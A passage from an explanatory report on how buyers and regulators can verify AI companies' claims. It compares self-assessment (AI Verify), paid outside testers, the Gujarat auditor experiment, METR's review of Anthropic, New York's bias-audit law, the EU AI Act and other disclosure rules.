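Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another, but only 17% fits the individual scores they report.

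A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't agreed to publish proof of anything. They also had a good reason to keep some security measures secret, since a detailed description could help a thief.

Some high scores are equally hard to interpret. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people identify AI-generated audio and images, but several of them got them because they don't make models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

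The companies seem to have disclosed most where it helped their business. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that met the researchers' standard for sharing information with the government, and no company met the standard for helping citizens understand the technology.

The study can't show whether the commitments caused any of this, because nobody scored the 16 companies before they signed and there is no comparison group of companies that didn't sign. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest, but members such as Google and Microsoft may have had larger safety teams and published more anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly on what they did to meet their commitments, for example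 six months after making them, so that outsiders can tell what changed.

Companies made further promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. These are easier to check in one respect, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and anyone can see whether it did. The framework was supposed to explain what level of severe risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Checking whether a company follows its framework is much harder, because an outsider would need to see internal test results and know how managers responded to them.

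### How much of the evidence on pollution applies to AI?

Pollution is easier to measure than most harm from AI. King and Lenox could start from the number of pounds each plant released, but a bank has no such count of the creditworthy women its model wrongly rejected. King and Lenox still had to choose a toxicity scale, because a pound of arsenic is far more dangerous than a pound of isopropyl alcohol, and another EPA scale agreed with theirs only moderately.

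The disappointing results from Responsible Care are probably more relevant to AI because outsiders know less about a company's credit model than about a factory's emissions. A weak program can effectively hide its members' poor performance only when outsiders struggle to judge them for themselves. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

The good results from ISO 14001 are harder to apply to AI Verify. The main study measured whether factories obeyed existing laws, and Potoski and Prakash don't claim that the standard would work if those laws were weaker. Singapore's AI guidance is mostly voluntary, so a seller there may break no AI rule by not fixing a fairness gap, and a management system would then have no violation to prevent.

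Some differences favor AI Verify, however. Responsible Care belonged to a trade association, which could help its members by improving the industry's image without reducing pollution. AI Verify belongs to a government agency that also has to answer to the public. Software faults may also be cheaper to fix. A factory might need new equipment to cut its emissions substantially, while the seller might be able to retrain its credit model in a few days. If many sellers have unfair models only because they never checked, a free tool could achieve more than the pollution studies suggest.

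Singapore could find out with an experiment. IMDA could invite 100 companies to apply for expert help with the Toolkit, choose 50 at random to receive it immediately, and have the others wait a year. An outside tester would measure all 100 products at the start and again after a year, using data the companies hadn't seen. IMDA could publish only the averages for the two groups, so no company would have to reveal its faults.

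## Does an independent tester solve the problem?

An independent tester can answer some questions that a seller's own report leaves open. It could run the credit model on loan records the seller has never seen, ask for the documents behind a few "Yes" answers, and confirm that the tested model is the one for sale. But the seller usually chooses the tester, pays its fee and decides who sees the results. The bank may therefore get a more professional report that still contains only what the seller wants the bank to see.

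Singapore began organizing outside tests in 2025 and accrediting testing firms in 2026. Both steps make it easier to find a competent tester, but companies still hire their own testers.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the pilot in February 2025 and published its findings that May. It paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organizations that had generative AI applications. The applications included a chatbot for Changi Airport, a tool that drafts emails for wealth managers at Standard Chartered, and software for screening job candidates. Each tester had to come from outside the organization that built or deployed the application. The pilot covered only technical tests, not the governance procedures that make up most of AI Verify's checklist.

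Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble finding or creating suitable test data, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2025). A public benchmark can show whether a chatbot produces offensive content, but not whether it gives a passenger the right directions to a gate. To test the airport's chatbot, the testing firm Guardrails AI invented several types of user and generated large numbers of questions they might ask. A company that ran only a standard set of prompts would miss many of these questions.

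The pilot provides less evidence on whether outsiders restrain companies. Each deployer decided which risks mattered most, and the testers examined some of them. Accuracy was the most common concern, and unfair bias ranked well below it. One exception was MIND Interview, which makes the candidate-screening software. Its tester, Fairly, compared results by sex, by race, and by the two combined. Job applicants might want that test on every hiring tool, but the deployer decided whether to include it.

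All but one of the applications were already in use when the pilot tested them, although seven were still in beta or had a limited group of users. So the outside test can't have been a condition of release for most of them.

IMDA and the Foundation did not ask for access to the test results. Their report explains how the testers worked, but even the organizers may not know how many of the 17 applications did badly. Some testers also wanted to keep their methods private, which makes it harder for other experts to judge the tests.

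### A hospital's test in detail

The AI Verify Foundation (2025) also published a case study on Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore. The hospital had built an application that reads a patient's colonoscopy report and the laboratory report on any tissue removed. The application extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up care according to American guidelines. The hospital hoped to use it widely without a person checking every summary, so it needed a reliable way to catch errors automatically. It already scored the summaries with a popular open-source metric, but worried that the score might not match experts' judgment.

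SoftServe, a consulting firm, replaced the single score with separate tests. One compared the eight extracted facts with the correct answers the hospital's team had prepared with medical experts. Another compared the application's recommendation with the experts'. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as ordinary computer code to work out which recommendation each set of facts should lead to.

The application sometimes made the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. Suppose a patient has one large polyp and several small ones, and the large one alone calls for an early return visit. An application that miscounts the small polyps will still give this patient the right advice, so a test that checks only the recommendation would miss the error. The same error could lead to the wrong advice for a patient who has only small polyps.

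SoftServe also found that extracting the facts one at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting all eight at once, which gave the hospital a practical way to improve its application. The whole exercise took only about 30 hours of the two teams' time.

The test gave patients more limited assurance. The hospital selected the roughly 100 reports and supplied the correct answers. SoftServe designed a check for inconsistencies among those answers but didn't run it during the pilot. Its own code also left out a few unusual cases. Even if the application had made the right recommendation for all 100 reports, its true error rate could have been as high as 3%. According to the case study, 100 documents cannot capture the variety of real reports, and a sample of 1,000 might be used to measure real-world accuracy.

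The results are confidential, so a patient can read how SoftServe tested the application but can't find out how often it was wrong. SoftServe also developed the evaluation method with the hospital, which made it more of an adviser than an independent assessor. If the hospital later wanted an independent assessment of the application, it would do better to hire a different firm.

### The Sandbox and the accreditation of testers

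By July 2025, Singapore had turned the pilot into a standing program. IMDA/AIVF's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) sets out the rules. The company and the tester keep the results confidential unless either asks to share them. Regulators may observe unless the participant objects, and nobody certifies the application at the end.

Participants must publish a description of the test, including the risks they considered and how they decided what counted as a good result. This improves on the AI Verify sample report because readers can judge whether the company set itself an easy target, though they can't tell whether it met that target.

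IMDA charges nothing for introductions and guidance, but the tester may charge the company. As of July 2025, IMDA was working toward subsidizing part of that fee, and the money would go to the company rather than the tester. IMDA and AIVF also acknowledge that a testing firm may use the Sandbox to win business, especially if it has already done one test for free. A firm that hopes to turn a free test into a paid contract has a reason to please the company it is testing.

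The Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2026). That total probably includes the 17 from the pilot, since the latest group had 13. These tests are useful for learning how to test, but they cover a tiny fraction of the AI applications that companies use.

Companies also needed a way to tell good testers from bad ones. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, said that companies encouraged to get proper testing naturally ask, "who can I trust as a tester?" In response, she announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. The AI Verify Foundation launched it on 14 October with five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five are also listed among the pilot's testers.

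To qualify, a firm must show technical competence in the testing services it offers, with IMDA's Starter Kit as one of the guidelines. It also needs a relevant track record, sound finances, enough capacity, and a commitment to doing business in Singapore. The Foundation charges no fees, so it has no financial reason to lower its standards to attract applicants. Accreditation lasts for 12 months.

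Accreditation covers the tester's competence in particular kinds of testing, not the products it tests. In AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, stressed that an accredited firm may not be able to test every type of AI system. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* adds that accreditation does not guarantee that an AI system is safe, that an assessment does not cover later changes to the product, and that the buyer remains responsible for accepting the risk. The program is for firms that test generative AI applications, so it would help the bank choose a tester for its chatbot more than for its credit model.

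The published criteria don't address a tester's independence from its clients. For example, they don't limit how much of a tester's income may come from one client, or stop a firm from testing an application it helped to improve. This is a significant omission, because ISO/IEC's definition of accreditation covers impartiality as well as competence. Resaro is also a premier member of the Foundation, and premier members normally get a vote on the Foundation's governing committee. That doesn't mean Resaro got special treatment, but the question wouldn't arise if a separate body accredited testers.

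### Why a paid outsider may still please the client

A testing firm that reports bad results risks losing the client to a more lenient competitor. A firm can be lenient without lying by agreeing to a narrow scope, accepting the client's explanation for an odd figure, or describing a large fairness gap as an area for improvement.

The earlier example of 100 credit models shows how much this could matter. An honest single test gave 28 bad results, and a good result raised the bank's confidence in a model from 70% to 87.5%. If paid testers turned half of the bad results into good ones, a good result would raise that confidence to only about 77%, too low to justify buying the model.

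A seller could also hire five honest testers and show the bank only the most favorable report, which could mislead the bank as much as the best of five self-run tests. The bank should therefore ask whether the seller hired any other testers and what they found.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors. An auditor visited a factory in three seasons, measured its pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

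On paper, the system had more safeguards than Singapore's new program. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

The safeguards did not work well. Another agency repeated the measurements and found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of the readings as within the legal limit. Many false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because much lower ones might have looked suspicious. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, less than a proper one would usually cost. Some auditors had presumably skipped measurements and made up the numbers.

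The experiment included all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers chose half of them at random for a new system with four changes. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, so a factory could not choose its own. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the cost of the work. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

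| | Singapore's Sandbox | Gujarat's ordinary system | Gujarat's experimental system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester | The company, sometimes with the Foundation's help | The factory | Random assignment |
| Who pays | The company, possibly with a subsidy | The factory | A central fund |
| Who sets the scope | The company and the tester | Regulation | Regulation |
| Who rechecks the work | Nobody has to | The regulator could, but rarely did | An independent agency, for 20% of readings |
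| Who sees the results | The company and the tester | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator |

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%, to about 6% of readings. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the factories assigned to them than for those that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come simply from using better auditors. Accreditation aims to help companies find competent testers, but a lack of competence doesn't seem to have been the main problem in Gujarat.

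Average pollution from factories in the experimental group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread in the readings, and the dirtiest factories improved the most. Duflo and colleagues think the factories cleaned up because they knew the regulator would receive more accurate reports. The dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an honest audit because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those far above the limit.

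The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

The effect on honesty seems more likely to carry over to AI than the effect on pollution. Testers of credit models have the same reason to please their clients as Gujarat's auditors did. But a factory that failed its audit risked a fine or closure, while a seller with an unfair model may face no penalty if only the seller and the tester see the result.

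Rechecking could be easier for some AI systems than for factories, whose pollution varies from day to day. A credit model normally gives the same prediction for the same loan record, so a second tester with the same files should get the same figures. Chatbots are harder to recheck because their answers vary, and three participants in Singapore's pilot had trouble getting repeatable results.

The AI Verify Foundation could try a version of the Gujarat system. Companies that wanted an officially recognized test would pay a fixed fee into a fund, the Foundation would pick an accredited tester at random, and a second tester would repeat one test in five. The Foundation already requires testers to renew their accreditation every year, so it could refuse renewal to those whose results repeatedly looked too favorable. Companies could no longer choose a tester they trust with their secrets, and some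 might stop volunteering.

### Scope and access

Even an honest tester can find only what its contract and access allow. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audits in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection. They identified five ways audit systems differ: how they choose what to audit, how independent the auditors are, what access and legal protection auditors get, what professional standards auditors follow, and what happens after the audit. Singapore's accreditation program mainly addresses professional standards.

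Scope matters because a company can use an excellent result on a narrow question to deflect a harder one. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a method from the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that this did not address the legal and ethical objections to how the company collected its photographs of faces. The bank's seller could likewise hire a reputable firm to test for a gender gap without asking it to test for a racial one.

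Government testers can miss things for the same reason. NIST, the US standards institute, regularly tested facial recognition software but for years did not measure differences between demographic groups. Gender Shades, a study by outside researchers, then found such differences. Once NIST added the comparison, it found that misidentification rates for Asian and African American people could be up to 100 times the rate for white men. The Gender Shades researchers chose their own question, which a contractor usually can't do.

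The term "third party" can hide this difference. Raji and colleagues note that many people would apply it to a hired consultant, though the consultant has a contract with the company. They reserve "external" oversight for people with no such ties, such as journalists and academics. These outsiders are freer to embarrass a company but often can't access its data or model. A journalist could send made-up applications to the bank's website, for instance, but couldn't check whether the seller had tested its model on the training records.

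A hired tester gets better access but may have trouble using it. Five participants in Singapore's pilot faced confidentiality, privacy or security constraints that affected access to test data, the applications' instructions and even the applications themselves. Most testers used their own testing platforms, which they struggled to install inside the companies' networks in the time available.

### METR's review of Anthropic

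A recent case shows what an outsider with unusually good access can add. In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report on the risks from its own AI. The company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the company added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

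In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

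The numerical correction was small, but the public version left out an important doubt, and readers could not have known this without seeing the private version. A bank that receives only a seller's finished report has the same problem. An outsider who can compare that report with the seller's internal documents may learn more than an outsider who reruns the published tests.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data. METR accepted no payment except free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyze data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised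 if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The public cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a plausible reason, but readers can't judge whether it justified every cut.

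METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether its findings depended on that information. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than an AI Verify report, which gives the reader no sign of discarded test runs. A bank could ask a tester to negotiate the same right before starting work.

METR had weaker terms for a review it published two weeks earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if companies can veto reviews, the public may see only the favorable ones. Even without a veto, an unpaid evaluator that hopes to be invited back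 has some reason to soften its criticism.

### Grading how closely the tester looked

Both METR reviews are third-party assessments of the same company's risk report, but one was based on reading a document and the other on months of inside access. If both were labeled "independently tested", buyers would not see that difference. A scale that grades the depth of an assessment would help them.

Most existing grades describe the product rather than the testing. For example, techtouchasia's *Resaro, Partnership on AI further AI quality assurance discussion at ATxSummit* (2026) covers a method that scores AI products on five levels for qualities that matter in a particular use. Five levels may be more informative to a buyer than a pass or fail, but a top score means little if the tester spent two days on a handful of prompts that the seller chose.

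A simple scale for the credit model might start with a tester that only reads the seller's report. At the next level, the tester would run its own tests on records the seller had not seen. Above that, it would also see the log of earlier tests and interview the developers. At the highest level, someone the seller didn't choose would repeat a sample of the work without warning. A report could give the level next to the test results, along with who paid and what the seller removed. The tests would still need to suit the purpose, since even a thorough tester can use a poor fairness metric.

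### What outside testing costs

Many of the tests in Singapore's pilot took the two teams a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours. A small company could probably manage the first but not the second. The founder of one testing firm in the pilot complained of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" of testing for organizations without large security budgets.

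Thorough testing can also come too late. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's July models in November. A credit model may change less often, but if the seller retrains it every quarter, a three-month audit will describe a version that customers no longer use.

Good testers are hard to find as well. When the AI Verify Foundation announced the accreditation program, it considered technical testing services to be in short supply, according to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026). Even specialists make basic mistakes. In the pilot's report, the co-founder of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a fault that occurs 0.01% of the time. That many prompts would catch such a fault only about 63% of the time, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000.

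A large bank might therefore do better to test the credit model itself. It has its own loan records, its analysts know which errors are expensive, and it has no client to please. A small lender without analysts has more to gain from an outside tester. Loan applicants do too, because the bank's own tests would naturally focus on defaults, and someone else would have to check how many creditworthy people the model rejects.

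## Would compulsory disclosure solve the problem?

A law could require the company that sells the bank its credit model to test the model, publish the results, or pay a penalty if its claims were false. Governments have imposed versions of all three duties on AI companies, though they usually let the companies assess themselves to some extent. New York City's law on hiring software is the best studied of these laws.

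### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 restricts software that scores or screens job candidates. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The auditor must be independent, and the employer must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day. DCWP has enforced the law since July 2023.

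The law specifies which groups to compare and which measure to use, two choices that AI Verify leaves to the company. The groups are sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of them. The measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under such a rule, the company whose credit model approved 50% of group A and 68% of group B would have to report a ratio of 0.74 for group A, even though the model's error rates were equal for both groups.

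But the law has no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The employer also judges whether the law covers its tool. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties because their recruiters use the scores differently.

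For the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the report somewhere the students didn't look. It might also have had the audit done and hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that some employers complied but can't identify the ones that didn't. They contacted the employers, and 23 of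 the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

The argument that silence should count against a company therefore fails here too, because job seekers don't know who has something to disclose.

Some employers probably did hide bad results. In a companion study, auditors said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. They had reason to, because a company that leaves its audit unpublished risks a fine of at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although auditors in the companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that.

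In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analyzed all 116 public audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier figure is a share of ratios and this one is a share of audits. If 2.3% of ratios were low and each audit reported 20 independent ones, more than a third of audits would contain a low ratio.

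The published figures were often poor evidence. Some auditors lacked real applicants' records and used "test data" instead, which the law allows if there isn't enough historical data. In at least one case the auditor generated the scores with a random-number function, so the audit didn't measure how the tool treats people. Employers can also pool their data with other users of the same software, so an employer's audit may include few or none of its own applicants.

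Missing information was even more common. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If those 50 were all women the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150, or 27%. If they were all women it advanced, the rate would be 90 out of 150, or 60%. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's could then be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, though the published figure would be 0.8. By calculating such extremes, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could examine might really be below 0.8. The extreme cases are unlikely, and the share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

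Even finding the audits took hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last one, which erased the previous year's results.

### How the city enforced it

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP relied on complaints, but Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two about hiring tools in that period. One reason may be that complaints didn't get through. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

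DCWP had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. All 32 came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits, so this review could not have caught an employer that published nothing.

According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better reviews of audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, though their account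 of the findings largely matches DLA Piper's.

The city has since become better equipped to enforce the law. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities. The law's requirements haven't changed. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees.

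Local Law 144 changed some employers' behavior before anyone seriously enforced it. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some had stopped using the tools. Whether this helped candidates depends on who screens them now. Human recruiters may also be biased, and no law requires employers to publish bias audits of them.

### Europe's signed self-assessment

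The European Union's AI Act lets most providers of high-risk AI assess their own systems, but holds them legally responsible for the result. Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so the rules would cover the seller if it offered its model to a bank in Paris.

The Act calls this route "internal control". The seller checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that its technical documentation meets the requirements for the model, and that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. No outside body takes part. The main exception is biometric systems, such as facial recognition, whose sellers need an outside assessment unless they have fully applied official standards.

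The seller must then sign a declaration that the model conforms to the Act, register it in an EU database, and keep the documentation for ten years in case a national authority asks for it. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher). Giving an authority misleading information is a separate offense.

Unlike a company that uses AI Verify, the European seller has to make a declaration that can be false. It must also state the model's accuracy in the instructions it gives the bank, so the 50% figure in the AI Verify Foundation's sample report would have been much harder to miss.

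Europe also gives companies less room than New York does to exempt themselves. A provider may treat a system on the list as exempt if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk and documents its reasons. But the exemption isn't available for systems that profile people, as credit-scoring systems normally do.

The Act still leaves a lot to the seller's judgment. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure, and it sets no maximum gap between groups. The full technical file is for the authorities, so the bank would have to negotiate for it and a rejected applicant would probably never see it.

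None of these duties applies to credit models yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. So this route has not yet produced any compulsory declarations, and nobody knows how often they will be accurate or how often authorities will check them.

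### Public reports on managing risk

The OECD's voluntary register of company submissions is part of the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 began in 2023. Companies all answer the same questions, including how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents. The first 20 organizations to report, in 2025, included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The disclosed answers describe practices, and a company can describe a careful testing process without giving any results. A bank would learn whether the seller says it tests for bias, but the bank could also learn that from an AI Verify checklist if the seller chose to share it.

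California has made some disclosure compulsory for developers of the most powerful models. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

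The companies still do the assessments, and they may redact trade secrets and security details. But they have to describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can cost up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 turned a voluntary promise that many of these companies had made in Seoul into a legal duty, and it has already led to at least one public dispute. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework. Outsiders could argue about whether OpenAI had followed its rules because it had to publish them.

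The law wouldn't touch the bank's seller, whose model is far too small. Nor does it require anyone to publish a fairness gap.

### Penalties for misleading claims

A government can also leave testing voluntary and punish companies that misrepresent it. In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software for home security systems. The company had advertised its software as free of gender and racial bias and trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had used images of only about 100,000 people, and altered copies of them, and had no adequate evidence for its claim about bias.

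IntelliVision settled without paying a fine. The FTC's order became final in January 2025 and bars the company from making claims about accuracy or bias unless it has competent and reliable testing to support them. The FTC could point to tests by NIST, in which the software's error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. Regulators would find it harder to challenge a seller whose product no outsider had tested.

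Commissioner Andrew Ferguson supported the case but noted that people disagree about what makes software biased. Since IntelliVision hadn't said which meaning it intended, he thought it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation of its claim. By that standard, a seller couldn't safely call its credit model "unbiased" just because it showed no gap on one of ten fairness metrics.

Singapore has a comparable rule, but it protects fewer buyers. Under the Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act, a supplier commits an unfair practice if it makes a false claim or says something that could reasonably mislead a consumer. The Act's examples include claiming that a product has an approval or a performance characteristic that it doesn't have. Consumers can sue for up to S$30,000, and the competition and consumer commission can ask a court to stop the practice.

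The Act protects individuals who aren't buying purely for business, so it doesn't cover the bank. It also wouldn't cover most employers who read a claim like X0PA's that its software is "AI VERIFY certified". A rejected loan applicant would struggle to use the Act too, because only consumers who have entered into a transaction can sue under it.

The bank would have to rely on its contract or on Singapore's Misrepresentation Act. If a false statement of fact persuaded it to buy, it could claim damages unless the seller had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. But "We completed AI Verify" would usually be true, and leaving out four bad test runs is generally not a false statement unless the omission makes something else the seller said misleading. Singapore's law therefore discourages lying about a test more than it discourages selective reporting.

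### What each duty would add to an AI Verify report

| Duty | What it would add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| New York's audit law | A fixed measure and fixed groups, an outside auditor, and a summary that anyone can read | A pass mark, and a way to tell who should have published |
| Europe's internal control | A signed declaration, a stated accuracy, and records that authorities can inspect | An outside check before sale, and public test results |
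| The Hiroshima framework | A public account of each participant's practices, in a common format | Test figures, verification, and any duty to take part |
| California's SB 53 | Published rules, visible redactions, and penalties for false statements | Anything about credit models or fairness |
| Liability for misleading claims | A reason to claim no more than the tests support | Help for buyers when the seller makes no specific claim |

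A law like New York's would have changed the Foundation's sample report the most, because it would have required the comparison by race that the report left out, using the groups' real names.

Europe's rule would do more to deter unsupported "Yes" answers. A seller that ticks a box without supporting documents risks nothing under AI Verify, but a European inspector could ask for the documents and fine a seller that had none. New York's experience suggests that the threat of a fine will work only if inspectors actually request the documents.

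Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, would go further by having governments require audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under government oversight. In their hypothetical example, an insurer advertises "the fairest rates possible", and an auditor with access to its systems traces unfair prices in some neighborhoods to outdated accident data. Without that access, an outsider might notice the high prices but couldn't find the cause. The proposal depends on effective government oversight, which New York failed to provide.

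### What companies and regulators say against compulsion

Businesses object most strongly to laws that require outside approval before a product goes on sale. The New York City Council considered such a bill in October 2026. Tomkowitz (2026) testified against it for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*. He argued that it would burden widely used, low-risk software, and that lawmakers should settle the standards before enforcing them. He also warned that companies could face conflicting city, state and national rules.

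The point about standards is reasonable, since a seller can't comply with a fairness test that nobody has defined. It is a weaker argument against having to publish results, because New York defined a measure without setting a passing score. Tomkowitz's alternative for high-risk uses, a "risk-based assessment and documentation framework", sounds like Europe's internal control.

Cost is another objection. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission estimate that compliance will cost €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. A seller with 20 bank customers could recover the higher figure by charging each about €2,000, but a startup with one customer might drop the product. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments were "more cosmetic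 than real". In her view, the EU has only given itself more time.

Regulators also have practical reasons for hesitating. DCWP cited a lack of resources, and the EU postponed its rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Singapore's officials wanted companies to gain experience with testing before anyone wrote binding standards.

The hardest objection to answer is that a duty to publish can discourage companies from looking for faults. An American employer's lawyers may prefer that it never run an audit that could be used against it in court. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal agency has promised employers any protection for publishing such audits. Lawmakers could protect a company for a limited time while it fixes a fault it has disclosed, much as the EPA reduces penalties for factories that report their own violations. But a job applicant whom the model wrongly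 rejected might then lose the chance of compensation.
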